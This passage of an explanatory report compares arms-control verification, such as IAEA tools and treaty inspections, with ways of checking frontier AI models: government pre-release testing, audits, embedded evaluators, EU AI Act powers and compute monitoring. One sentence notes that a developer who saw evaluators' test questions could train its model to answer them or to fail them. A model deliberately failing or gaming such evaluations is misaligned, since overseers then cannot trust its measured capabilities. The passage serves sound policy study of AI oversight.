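In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used the same database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines six features, including how much access inspectors get and whether inspections are automatic. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, although biological weapons could be as deadly as nuclear ones.

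On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to politics. The superpowers had similar incentives to demand inspections and similar means to carry them out, while treaties with many members usually had weaker verification. But the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and several world powers scored 48.82, so a larger group can sometimes agree on strict checks.

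The researchers chose the weight of each feature, so different weights could change the ranking. The scores measure what a treaty allows inspectors to do, not whether they catch violations. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 53.74, but its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that violated the treaty.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes a more detailed approach. She looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, and considered how hard each would be to introduce. She discusses three at length:

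| IAEA tool | Possible AI equivalent | Feasibility | What it could reveal about a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers and other open sources | A public database of model releases, patents, hardware shipments and leaks | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission | Signs of an undeclared model, but rarely what it can do |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state owes | Extra disclosures about computing use, misuse and red-teaming results | Medium, because companies must agree | Test results, if the company chooses to share them |
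| An itemised list of nuclear material | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand it | How large a model the owner could train |

Krawec rates how easily someone could introduce each tool, and the last column is not part of that rating. The easiest tool to build would provide little direct evidence of ability, but it could still help check whether a declaration is complete, as satellite photographs did in North Korea.

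Krawec argues that the IAEA's strength comes from comparing what a state reports with what inspectors collect and what other sources reveal. This comparison works only if the sources are independent, as with a developer's own tests.

### What outsiders can check in December 2026

For most closed models, outside access still depends on the developer's consent.

| Arrangement | Access it gives | Can the developer decline? | Position in December 2026 |
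|---|---|---|---|
| US government tests of open-weight models | The weights, for as long as evaluators want | No | The testing centre has stopped publishing its research |
| US government agreements with developers | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Yes | Results no longer public |
| White House testing framework | Models up to 30 days before release | Yes | Terms apparently still unpublished |
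| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | Yes | First deadlines at the end of the month |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Yes | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September |
| EU AI Act | Documents, the model and its source code | Not without risking a fine | Enforcement powers in force since August |

Open-weight models are the easiest to check. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without relying on a declaration from its Chinese developer, Z.ai, because anyone can download the weights. It's as if an arms inspector could take home a working copy of a rival's missile. But the test can't show that GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's most dangerous model, because the weights don't reveal what other models the company has.

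CAISI needs the developer's help to evaluate closed models. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI made agreements with those three companies in May 2026, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, which solves one of the main problems in eliciting a model's capabilities.

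The public can no longer see CAISI's assessments. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told it in June to stop publishing while they put a new executive order into effect, although its internal work continued. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, says the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

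Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, it makes the centre's findings easier for opponents to dismiss as political than those of international inspectors.

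The executive order asks companies to let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is much longer than the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, but still too short for a laboratory trial. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished the testing framework but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra, but outsiders don't know what standard the government applied.

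*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Nobody can yet judge the audits, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve one whose tests are too weak to find a dangerous capability.

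Embedded evaluators could provide more continuous access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The closest precedent is the inspectors at Votkinsk, who could do their job because the treaty specified which vehicles they could examine. Evaluators at an AI company would similarly need the right to see unreleased models and failed tests, and to report concerns without the company's approval.

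The European Union has the strongest formal powers in the table. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble a challenge inspection, except that the Commission can act without one state accusing another.

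Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. A compulsory audit doesn't require the developer's consent, but it can still be incomplete if the developer chooses which records the auditor sees. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work also has a reason to be less thorough.

### How far the comparison holds

Computing power is the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. Inspectors can count or measure these, so Daley considers them sensible to monitor for now. But computing power is only a proxy for ability. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a state could get the same ability with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and wouldn't have to declare the run. A model can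 also gain abilities after training if its user lets it compute for longer, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

Inspectors can't detect copied model weights the way they detect missing nuclear material, because copying leaves the original file in place. At a nuclear plant, they compare the material on site with the amount that should be there. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, they know to look for the other 8. With a model, they would have to detect the copying itself, or discover the model before anyone could copy it.

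Inspection methods also become outdated much faster for AI than for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors with the right skills are expensive, too. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 20 such engineers at $500,000 each.

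Giving inspectors access can expose secrets even if they never see a model. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could expand its computing. Daley describes how this can make agreement harder. A state that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival state then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis may detect more cheating, but can also extract more secrets from the same data.

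Managed access could reduce this problem. Evaluators could bring their own test questions to a developer's secure computers and take away only the scores. The questions need protection too, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to answer them or to fail them. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of sensitive information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole treaty against a state determined to spy.

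Those who think enough of arms control transfers to AI mostly accept these differences and propose less ambitious agreements. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would notify each other before large training runs, without limiting what either could build. This could reduce surprises even if it missed some small runs. It would only make sense if both sides valued the warning, and a country that expected a permanent advantage from being first would have little reason to give it.

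Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically. No state would have to accuse another, and the need to do so is the main reason that challenge inspections go unused. However, states would first have to agree on which patterns count as unusual, and a new training method could make those patterns obsolete.

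Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and agreed triggers would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data. That seems right for agreements between rival states. It is less convincing for a government and the companies under its jurisdiction, because CAISI already tests models without safeguards and the EU already has the power to demand source code.

Arms control also offers a precedent for developing verification methods before there is political agreement to use them. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Many of these methods later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley suggests that governments, AI companies and chip makers run similar joint trials, but in short cycles, to measure what each monitoring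 method detects, how quickly it detects it and what information it leaks.
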